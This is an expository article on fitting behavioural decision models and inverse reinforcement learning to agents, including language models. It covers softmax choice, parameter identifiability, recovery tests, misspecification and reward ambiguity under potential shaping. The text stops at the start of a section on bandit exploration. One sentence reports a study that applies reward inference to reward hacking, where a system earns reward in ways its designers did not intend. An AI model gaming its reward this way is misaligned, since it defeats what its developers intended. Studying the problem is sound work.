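# Fitting behavioural decision models to AI agents: when the parameters can be identified and what they mean

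## How a decision model is fitted, and what it means for a parameter to be identifiable

A decision model is a formula that gives the probability of each choice in each situation. It has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Psychologists and economists have long fitted such models to people's choices and interpreted the parameters as personal traits, such as how much risk people will accept, how fast they learn from a reward, and how much less they value a reward next year than one today. Researchers now do the same with artificial agents, especially language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. For example, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) estimates how much weight several of these programs give to informing a listener compared with social and self-presentational aims.

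The method has two weak points. Fitting software nearly always returns a parameter estimate, even when the agent's choices don't determine it. And an estimate that the choices do determine may still describe nothing about the agent beyond those choices.

### From values to choice probabilities

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure $4 and a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing. A decision model first gives each option a value, commonly by assuming that x dollars have a utility of x^a. An exponent a below 1 makes the agent risk-averse, because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. With a = 0.5, the sure $4 has a utility of √4 = 2, and the coin flip has an expected utility of half of √10, about 1.58.

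Neither people nor language models take the higher-valued option every time, so the model also needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out for newcomers to the field. An option's choice probability is proportional to the exponential of its value V times a parameter β:

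P(option k) = exp(β·V_k) / [sum of exp(β·V_i) over all options i]

β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it always takes the best option. With two options only the difference in value matters, and the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal β(V_A − V_B). In the example the coin flip is worth 0.42 less than the sure money. With β = 2 its log-odds are −0.84 and the agent takes it 30% of the time. With β = 20 the agent would take it about once in 4,300 choices.

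Fitting reverses this calculation, inferring parameters from choices. Suppose the agent faces the question ten times and takes the coin flip three times. The pair a = 0.5, β = 2 gives each flip a probability of 0.30 and each refusal 0.70. Multiplying these over the ten choices gives the pair's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices if those were the true values. Researchers work with its logarithm, here −6.1. A risk-neutral pair, a = 1 with β = 2, gives each flip a probability of 0.88 and has a log-likelihood of −15.3, which makes the observed choices about 9,500 times less probable. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the pair with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian fit combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution of plausible parameter values fixed beforehand, to produce a new distribution over the parameters, the posterior. If the agent learns as it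 goes, the log-likelihood is still a sum of logarithms, but the probability of each action is conditional on everything that happened before it (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*).

### What the choices can determine

The model predicts that the agent takes the coin flip 30% of the time both with a = 0.5 and β = 2 and with a = 0.25 and β = 1.6. Repeating the question ten million times would not show which pair is correct, because the question yields only one probability and the model has two unknowns.

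A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values predict the same choices, so unlimited data would determine its value. A whole model is identifiable when the map from its parameters to choice probabilities is one-to-one. In the example, a second question can distinguish the two pairs of parameter values. If the agent is offered the same coin flip against a sure $2, the first pair predicts that it takes the flip 58% of the time, and the second predicts 38%. *Predictive power of non-identifiable models* makes the general point that non-identifiability depends on both the model and the dataset, and that additional data can sometimes remove it.

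Sometimes no question of this sort can separate the parameters. If we double every utility, so that the sure $4 is worth 4 and the coin flip 3.16, and halve β to 1, the log-odds are still −0.84. The predictions for every other choice the model covers also stay the same, because β and the utilities enter them only as a product. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing either, because the predictions depend only on differences in utility. The zero and the unit of utility are therefore conventions, like the zero and the degree of a thermometer, and β has no meaning until the researcher has fixed the unit. The power function above fixes it implicitly by giving one dollar a utility of 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), whose illustrative application is to language models, sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1, which leaves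 K − 2 utilities to estimate when there are K outcomes. On that scale, β is the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst when both are certain.

The convention is harmless as long as readers take it into account. If an agent's utility is linear in money, its β is a hundred times larger when money is measured in dollars rather than cents, so β values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same scale. Other many-to-one maps cause more serious problems, and under some of them no data can distinguish between whole reward functions.

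### Four questions about a fitted number

A report that some agent has a risk-aversion exponent of 0.5 invites four questions:

1. Is the parameter identifiable in principle, given the model and the situations the agent faced?
2. Do the data at hand estimate it with useful precision?
3. Is the model right for this agent?
4. Does the number predict or explain anything beyond the choices that produced it?

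A parameter that meets the second condition is practically identifiable, and one that meets the fourth is diagnostically useful. A parameter can easily meet one condition and fail another. For example, the two coin-flip questions separate the rival pairs in principle, but the predictions for the second question, 58% and 38%, are only 20 points apart, and with ten repetitions an observed percentage has a standard error of about 16 points. With a hundred repetitions the error falls to 5 points, which is small enough to tell the pairs apart.

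Researchers check precision mainly by parameter recovery. They pick parameter values, simulate choices from the model at those values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the values they picked. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a simple learner that chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8. The model has two parameters: a learning rate, which governs how far each outcome shifts the learner's estimate of a machine's value, and β, which governs how consistently the learner chooses the machine it values more. Estimates of β were close to the true values between 1 and 10. Outside that range, estimates of both parameters were less accurate. When β is very large, increasing it further hardly changes any choices, so the estimate can end up at the edge of the range allowed in fitting.

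Recovery can thus succeed in one region of the parameter space and fail in another, and Wilson and Collins advise testing it over the range of values fitted to the real data. Two recent papers do this. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) simulates data from each agent's fitted values and refits the model 15 times. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) does the same for each human participant and also reports low correlations between parameters, which is evidence that they capture separate effects.

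Parameter recovery can fail badly even when the model is correct. Diffusion models treat a decision as noisy evidence that drifts until it reaches one of two boundaries, and researchers fit them to both choices and response times. In *Lévy Versus Wiener*, the R² between true and estimated values of the distance between the boundaries was 0.99 for the simplest version of the model. A fuller version adds a parameter for how much the starting point varies from trial to trial. The R² for that parameter was 0.07, even though the model was fitted to data it had generated. Fitting still produces an estimate in such cases, so a researcher who skipped the recovery test could mistake it for a reliable one.

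Poor recovery may be due to too few data, a parameter that is not identifiable at all, or a mistake in the code, and the researcher cannot tell which from the recovery alone. For Bayesian fits, the researcher can check the computation separately with simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The researcher draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the posterior, and notes where the true value ranks among a set of draws from that posterior. Over many rounds, every rank should come up equally often. If the true values fall too often in the middle, the computed posteriors are too wide. If they pile up at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, and a lopsided pattern indicates bias. Many rounds are needed because correct code may miss the true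 value on an unlucky dataset, while faulty code that overstates the uncertainty may appear to capture it.

Talts and colleagues limit simulation-based calibration to checking the computation and do not claim that it guarantees the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Nor does a pass imply that the data were informative. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, points out that earlier versions of the check could never catch an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true value and the supposed posterior draws then come from the same distribution, and the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the draws. Also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood, fixes this problem. Even the improved check will pass a parameter that is not identifiable, provided the software correctly reports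 how little the data have narrowed it down.

Hierarchical Bayesian fitting can make parameter estimates more precise. It fits many agents at once, assuming that their parameters come from a common distribution. It learns this distribution from the data and uses it to pull each agent's estimate toward the group average. Suppose one agent's choices alone give an estimated risk exponent of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2, while exponents in the group average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is 0.58. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, which concerns a task where the better option switches from time to time, estimates made with a prior learned from the group were far more reliable than maximum-likelihood estimates. But where an agent's choices carry almost no information about a parameter, the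 method returns something close to the group average, and the resulting similarity between agents can be mistaken for a finding about them. With language models, researchers also need to justify the assumption of a common distribution, since a handful of models from a few companies, some of them versions of one another, is hardly a sample from a common population.

Unlike these procedures, held-out prediction at least partly tests whether the model is right for the agent. The researcher fits the model to some of the choices and tests it on the rest. An extreme case in Wilson and Collins shows why the data are held back. A "model" with one parameter per choice fits every dataset perfectly but predicts nothing. Where holding data back is impractical, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter; lower scores are better.

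A model can predict an agent's choices well without having the right mechanism. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated learner does a task where the good option becomes the bad one partway through. A model that only repeats past choices predicts the learner's next choice better than a model that responds to reward, because the learner tends to repeat itself. But when the repeating model makes its own choices, it does not adjust to the change in rewards. Simulating the fitted model and comparing its behaviour with the learner's revealed this failure, which the prediction scores did not show.

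Held-out choices usually come from the same task, so predicting them well does not answer the fourth question. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) examined that question with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks in one session. The learning rate for good outcomes averaged 0.22 in one task, 0.77 in another and 0.07 in the third. The averages might differ only because the tasks call for different learning rates, but people's learning rates in one task also did not predict their rates in another. Decision-noise parameters did predict each other across tasks, although less well than the precision of the estimates would have allowed. The study compared and validated its models carefully, so poor modelling is not the obvious explanation.

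A model that fits better may not have more useful parameters. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that searches for models of human behaviour and checks the fitted parameters against outside measures of the participants. In a planning task, the weight people put on planning ahead rose with IQ and fell with age, consistent with earlier work. In a learning task, removing one step of the search led to models with a substantially better BIC, but most of their parameters had no significant association with measures outside the task. These are representative runs and not a systematic comparison, but they show that fit and association with outside measures can conflict as standards for choosing a model.

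### When the model is wrong

Misspecification is the situation in which the agent does not choose by any version of the fitted model. There is then no true parameter value for the estimates to approach. They do settle down as data accumulate, though, and Stanford lecture notes give a short argument for where. Let g be the agent's real choice distribution and f_θ the model's distribution at parameter value θ. Then

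average log-likelihood of θ = (a term that depends only on g) − D(g, f_θ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the real ones. The first term is the same for every θ, so maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the divergence. The estimates converge to the closest-fit parameters, those whose predictions come nearest to the agent's behaviour. Statisticians call these values pseudo-true, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes them as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification".

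The closest-fit value of a parameter can change with the order in which options are listed, even when the agent stays the same. For example, an agent might value option A above option B by 1 unit and have β = 2, but also favour whichever option comes first, which adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing that option. When A comes first, the log-odds of choosing A are 4, and the agent chooses it 98% of the time. When A comes second, the two effects cancel and the agent chooses it half the time. A researcher who shuffles the order evenly and fits a softmax model with no order effect sees A chosen in 74% of cases and estimates β at 1.05. More data would only shrink the error bar around 1.05. If she had always listed A first, she would have estimated β at 4, and if she had always listed it second, at 0.

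Suppose the researcher now runs a recovery test. She simulates choices from her model at β = 1.05, refits the model, and gets 1.05 back. The test succeeds because the simulated agents follow the fitted model by construction. It never compares the model with the real agent, which leans toward the first option, so even a perfect recovery cannot detect misspecification. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* treats recovery as a check that results are self-consistent, "whether or not the model is reflective of reality". Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a best-case scenario. The researcher could find the error in this example by separating the choices by option order, since the model predicts 74% in both orders, while the agent shows 98% in one and 50% in the other.

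Leaving out a component distorts the remaining parameters in realistic models too. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner that preferred the left-hand machine. Fitting a model without that preference made the estimates of both the learning rate and β worse, and adding the preference corrected them. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* reports a similar exercise with a model of response times. The simulated data contained variability in the starting point, and when the fitted model left it out, three of the other parameters were markedly underestimated and two markedly overestimated. The same exercise recovered the parameter for starting-point variability rather poorly, but the paper still recommends including it when the data show many fast errors. So a parameter can be worth including because it improves the estimates of others, even if its own estimate is too unreliable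 to interpret.

Misspecification may also explain the unstable learning rates in the three-task study. Two of the three models in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* have no term for the habit of repeating choices regardless of reward, and the third has one that covers only the previous choice. If the omission biases the learning rate by a different amount in each task, the same person will seem to learn at different speeds.

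A closest-fit value can be a fair summary of behaviour in the situations that produced it, but the case for using it in decisions that depend on the real quantity is weaker. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study a class of linear estimation problems and ask when a Bayesian who knows that the model may be wrong would end up believing the closest-fit value. She does so under some priors, but small changes to those priors undo the result, and they conclude that such values are relevant to decisions only in special cases. They also derive confidence intervals for the true parameter that keep their stated coverage on average, over the priors they consider, however large the misspecification.

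### From human subjects to artificial agents

Much of this theory comes from econometrics, where the standard reference for estimation under a wrong model is a 1982 paper by Halbert White. Psychology supplied the choice and learning models and much of the practical experience of how they fail. One recurrent failure is called sloppiness, a term borrowed from physics and systems biology. A sloppy model's predictions respond sharply to changes in some combinations of parameters and hardly at all to others, so several parameters can change together with little visible effect. *Parameter estimation and identifiability in a neural population model for electro-cortical activity* distinguishes sloppiness, a wide spread of sensitivities across parameters, from non-identifiability, in which different parameter values give the same or nearly the same predictions.

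A person may answer slowly because she demands a lot of evidence or because her eyes and fingers are slow. A talk listed in MathPsych's *Statistics & Identifiability* (2026) shows that one model of response times cannot reliably separate these two causes in certain situations. Smith, Vasishth and Engbert (2024), in *Investigating parameter identifiability and "sloppiness" in a dynamical model of reading*, examine a model of eye movements for identifiability problems and remark that cognitive science has given such problems little attention. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strong correlations between parameters impair both their estimation and their interpretation. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma, in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, find that some values of a parameter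 are easier to recover than others, in ways that depend on the experiment's design.

Researchers can measure choice probabilities more precisely in AI agents than in people. A person gets tired and remembers her last answer, but a researcher can put the same question to a fresh copy of a language model a thousand times. Some language models also expose the probability of each possible next word, so when the answer is a single word, the researcher can read off the 30% instead of estimating it from repetitions. This added precision would not have separated the rival pairs in the coin-flip example, because both gave exactly the same probability, and it does not remove an unmodelled bias toward the first option.

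A language model's choice probabilities depend on its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds in a choice between two single-word answers. The agent that took the coin flip 30% of the time would then take it 16% of the time, and its fitted β would rise from 2 to 4 with no change in its preferences. A β for a language model therefore means little unless the sampling temperature is reported with it.

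The researcher may also know things about an artificial agent that nobody knows about a person, such as the reward it received in training or an instruction to behave cautiously. She can then compare her estimate with a known fact about the agent, which is a better test than recovering parameters from data simulated by her own model.

Parameters fitted to a language model are, however, harder to interpret than those fitted to a person. When psychologists fit a learning rate to a person, they have independent evidence from neuroscience and a century of experiments that people do something like updating values from rewards. In that tradition, as Ostwald and colleagues explain, the artificial agent is a hypothesis used to explain human behaviour. We have no comparable reason to think that a language model assigns utilities to outcomes and then chooses among them with noise. The model may also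 be the wrong unit of study. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that the behaviour of AI agents emerges from the whole system, including memory, tools and context, so a parameter fitted in one such setting may reflect the setting as much as the model. A good fit does not show that the parameters describe how the model decides because, as Ostwald and colleagues observe, a sufficiently unconstrained cost function can make any policy optimal without explaining it.

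## Inferring an agent's reward from everything it does

In the coin-flip example, repeating the question could not separate the rival parameter values. The same problem arises when an agent takes many actions in sequence. Suppose an observer has unlimited data, so she knows what the agent does in every situation it can encounter, and she wants to know what it is trying to achieve. Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

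*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. One is to get a machine to imitate an expert, for which any reward that helps with the imitation will do, even if it differs from the expert's actual reward. The other is to understand the agent, which requires finding the reward it actually has.

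The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize its expected total discounted reward.

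### Different rewards, same behaviour

In a simple example, a robot is either at its dock or in a field, and each turn it stays or moves to the other place. Moving to the field gives a reward of −1, staying in the field gives 1, and the other two actions give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in the field forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Leaving the dock is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while waiting a turn before leaving is worth only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The best policy is to go to the field and stay there.

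A second reward function produces the same policy:

| State and action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the dock, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At the dock, go to the field | −1 | 8 |
| In the field, stay and work | 1 | 0 |
| In the field, return to the dock | 0 | −10 |

The second column comes from the first by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here Φ is 0 at the dock and 10 in the field. Along any path that starts at s₀, the additions sum to

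[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounting shrinks the last one to zero. Shaping therefore changes the total of every path from s₀ by the same amount, and the best path stays the best. In the example, leaving the dock is still worth 8 and waiting 7.2. In the field, staying still beats leaving by 2.8.

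The robot has different motives in the two columns. In the first, it puts up with the journey for the sake of the work. In the second, the work is worth nothing to it, but it likes arriving and hates leaving. An observer who knows everything the robot does in this environment cannot tell which motives it has.

### An unknown planner

The observer has so far assumed that the robot maximizes its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function paired with a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour if its planner, applied to its reward, yields the observed policy.

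At least three pairs of reward and planner are compatible with the robot's policy. The first combines the original reward with a rational planner. The second reverses the sign of every reward and uses an anti-rational planner, which always seeks the lowest total reward. In the third, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it, because someone has hard-wired the robot to leave the dock and stay in the field. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner that ignores its input can be combined with any reward. Observing the robot in new environments does not help either, because the first two pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment.

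A helper acting on the agent's behalf who picks the second of these pairs will work against everything the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that a helper who assumes nothing about the planner cannot hedge well. For any policy she follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

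Scientists often deal with this kind of underdetermination by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument that simplicity does not help has four steps:

1. Any compatible pair already contains the policy. Given a program that outputs the planner and the reward, a short addition applies one to the other and outputs the policy.
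2. Short programs turn the policy into degenerate pairs. One makes a planner that always returns the policy and sets the reward to zero. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of that reward and makes the planner take the smallest.
3. Starting from the simplest compatible pair, these additions produce any of the degenerate pairs at a cost of at most c bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum.
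4. Reversing the signs in the intended pair, the one that a sensible judge of the agent would give, also changes its length by at most c bits. The intended reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

The argument depends on the programming language. The intended pair is the simplest in a language that encodes it as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This seems a minor weakness, because the operations involved are about as basic as possible.

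A larger problem is that being within c bits does not make two pairs equally probable. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. The proof does not establish which pair is simpler. For the reversed reward, the difference is unlikely to favour the intended pair, since "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally long instructions in most languages.

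A preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the intended pair only if the intended pair's description is appreciably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their evidence concerns people. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

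This evidence does not carry over to every artificial agent. Suppose a program plays a game by searching ahead for the highest score. Its search routine and scoring rule may be the shortest description of its behaviour, in which case no other pair is simpler than the intended one. But other pairs would be equally simple, so simplicity would still not be enough to infer the reward. Someone could find the scoring rule by reading the code, but that would not be inferring it from the program's choices.

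Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply. People must already share such assumptions, since they judge one another's motives from behaviour and often agree.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turn this conclusion into a general framework. A forward planner maps parameters to behaviour, and an inverse planner maps behaviour back to parameters. The researcher divides the parameters into a normative part, which she fixes, and a descriptive part, which she learns from the data. Most inverse reinforcement learning fixes everything except the reward and assumes near-optimal behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues also want to learn other parameters, such as how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how biased her beliefs are. Applying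 the inverse planner and then the forward planner projects the observed behaviour onto the behaviours that the model can express, much as fitting a misspecified model gives the closest-fit parameters. The framework makes the assumptions explicit, but it doesn't determine which parameters the researcher should fix. Studies that fit preferences and planning jointly in games must also make that choice.

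### What a known choice rule restores

The most common normative assumption is a choice rule with a known β. Let Q(s,a) be the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies softmax to these totals, which it calculates as if it will act optimally from the next step on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent also applies softmax, but it gets a bonus for the randomness of its choices, weighted by 1/β, and its totals include the bonuses it expects later. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational version of the robot leaves the dock 69% of the time and stays in the field 94% of the time, because the differences in Q are 0.8 and 2.8.

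Knowing the rule excludes the anti-rational and hard-wired pairs. The choice probabilities also reveal how much better one action is than another, which the behaviour of a perfect maximizer does not. But potential shaping leaves these differences unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the remaining ambiguity exactly, for the maximum-causal-entropy rule and rewards that depend on state and action. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes π the agent's best policy and v(s) the value of being in state s:

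R(s,a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

The observer knows π but not v, so v is free. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined. The robot has four rewards and two independent choice probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

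A second environment can distinguish between the two reward functions if they predict different behaviour there. Suppose the robot's reward stays the same but its discount factor falls to 0.4. Under the first reward function, future work no longer justifies the journey. Going to the field is worth −1 + 0.4 × 1.67 = −0.33, so the robot does best to stay at the dock. Under the second, leaving the dock still earns 8 at once, so the robot leaves.

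Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward when they are value-distinguishing. Write γ and E for the discount factor and the expectation over next states in one environment, and γ̃ and Ẽ for those in the other. The condition is that the equation

w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[w̃(s′)], for every state and action,

holds only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The two policies then either determine the reward up to an added constant or show that no single reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plainer reading: identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same result.

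The condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test. It uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action. Each block consists of I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ are the matrices of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the robot with discount factors 0.9 and 0.4, the rank is 3, as required.

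Some rewards fail the test however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one whose changes depend only on its own previous value, such as the weather. If the robot gets a bonus for sunshine, every policy earns the same bonus, so the robot's behaviour cannot reveal it.

Passing the test does not guarantee a precise estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the measured probabilities do not become large errors in the solution. In the robot's case, the largest possible error in the difference in value between the two places is inversely proportional to the gap between the discount factors. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 pass the rank test just as 0.9 and 0.4 do, but the largest possible error is fifty times as large. With discount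 factors this close, the reward is identifiable but may not be practically identifiable.

Restricting the reward can remove the need for a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state and moves have deterministic outcomes, one environment is enough if and only if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if an agent could reach either in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two, or if a chain of such links connects them. The robot's dock and field are linked because the robot can reach both from the dock. The observer can also test whether the reward depends only on the state. If the reward depended only on the robot's location, the log-odds of ending up in the field would be the same from either place. They are 0.8 from the dock and 2.8 from the field, so such a reward cannot explain the behaviour.

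### Which ambiguities matter

Rewards can also depend on where an action happens to lead, and this creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a beach or a forest with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the beach and 0 for the forest have the same average as 0 for the beach and 4 for the forest, so the agent's choices cannot reveal which place it prefers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a change S′-redistribution. They work out what remains undetermined for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount and a known environment:

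| What the observer knows | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Error-free rankings of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward; at most any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards; also rewards for impossible moves |
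| Softmax comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible moves |

The last two rows show that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. If the judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another 70% of the time in one comparison and 99% of the time in a second, we can infer from the percentages how large the differences in reward are. This advantage depends on the mistakes having exactly the softmax form.

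The remaining ambiguity does no harm when the goal is to find a good policy for the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A softmax policy leaves only the first two undetermined, so any reward compatible with it can be used for this purpose.

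The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a strong wind blows the robot back to the dock after every turn in the field. Under the first reward function, a round trip earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the robot should stay at the dock. An observer who inferred the rewards in the table's second column would calculate 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 and predict that the robot shuttles back and forth forever. The shaped reward for working in the field should be −9, not 0, under the new dynamics, but she cannot correct it without knowing Φ. The problem is worse if rewards depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues show that, for every state and action whose dynamics have changed, the inferred average reward could then be any number.

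Economists need this kind of prediction. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades. Its effect depends on what investors want from trading, so it cannot be predicted just from how they behave without the tax. They also give conditions under which observing two agents is enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment, even though the reward remains undetermined.

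The ambiguity also matters when someone reads the reward as a description of the agent. On that reading, whether the robot values its work depends on one entry in the table, and shaping can give that entry any value.

### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

All these guarantees assume that the agent follows the observer's choice rule exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which departures from the rule leave the inference sound. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the agent departs from it at all. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. But to be sure of ranking all policies correctly, an observer who assumes either Boltzmann rationality or the maximum-causal-entropy rule can be wrong only about β.

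Neither rule is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the Boltzmann-rational robot has the first reward function and γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.4. One reward function that fits its choice probabilities perfectly gives 5.2 for staying at the dock, 10 for leaving it, 0 for staying in the field and −6.8 for returning. If she gives this reward to an agent that really has γ = 0.9, staying at the dock for ever is worth 52 and leaving is worth 46. The agent will stay at the dock, and if it starts in the field it will go back. The inferred reward therefore makes the opposite behaviour optimal. Because it fits every choice probability, more data from the same environment would not reveal the mistake.

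The 2022 theorems count any difference in how two rewards rank policies, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error. They remove the differences due to shaping, S′-redistribution and scale, then compute the distance between the resulting rewards. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

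These results show what can happen, but typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) also found large errors in experiments with wrong behavioural models, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Improving the choice rule is therefore worthwhile, although the observer cannot assume that a nearly correct rule gives a nearly correct reward.

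### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers train many language models on rewards learned from human judgements, and those rewards are hard to inspect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* recommends inverse reinforcement learning for analysing such systems. *IR³* (2026) applies a version of it to reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend.

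We can apply the formula from Cao and colleagues to a language model by treating the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Because the text has an end, we can set γ to 1. When we add up the rewards for all the words in an answer, the unknown values v cancel, except for the value of the prompt. The total reward for an answer is then (1/β) times the logarithm of its probability, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The model's outputs therefore determine the difference in total reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not how the reward is divided among the words or how answers to different prompts compare.

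Even these reward differences depend on the assumed choice rule. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 2% and answer B a probability of 0.5%. With β = 1, the inferred reward for A is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than for B. But developers often penalize a model during training for moving away from its starting version, and Jarrett and colleagues include planners with such a penalty in their framework. Under that rule, the inferred reward depends on how far training has changed each probability. If the starting version gave A a probability of 4% and B a probability of 0.25%, training has halved A's probability and doubled B's, so the inferred reward for B is 1.39 higher than for A. Both rules fit the model's outputs equally well, but they rank the two answers in opposite orders.

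## Exploration parameters fitted to bandit algorithms and language models

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, and tries to earn as many points as it can without knowing how many each arm gives on average. It can exploit, by choosing the arm with the best average so far, or explore, by trying another arm in case it is better. The researcher sets the rewards, so she doesn't have to infer the agent's goal and can focus on inferring how it explores.

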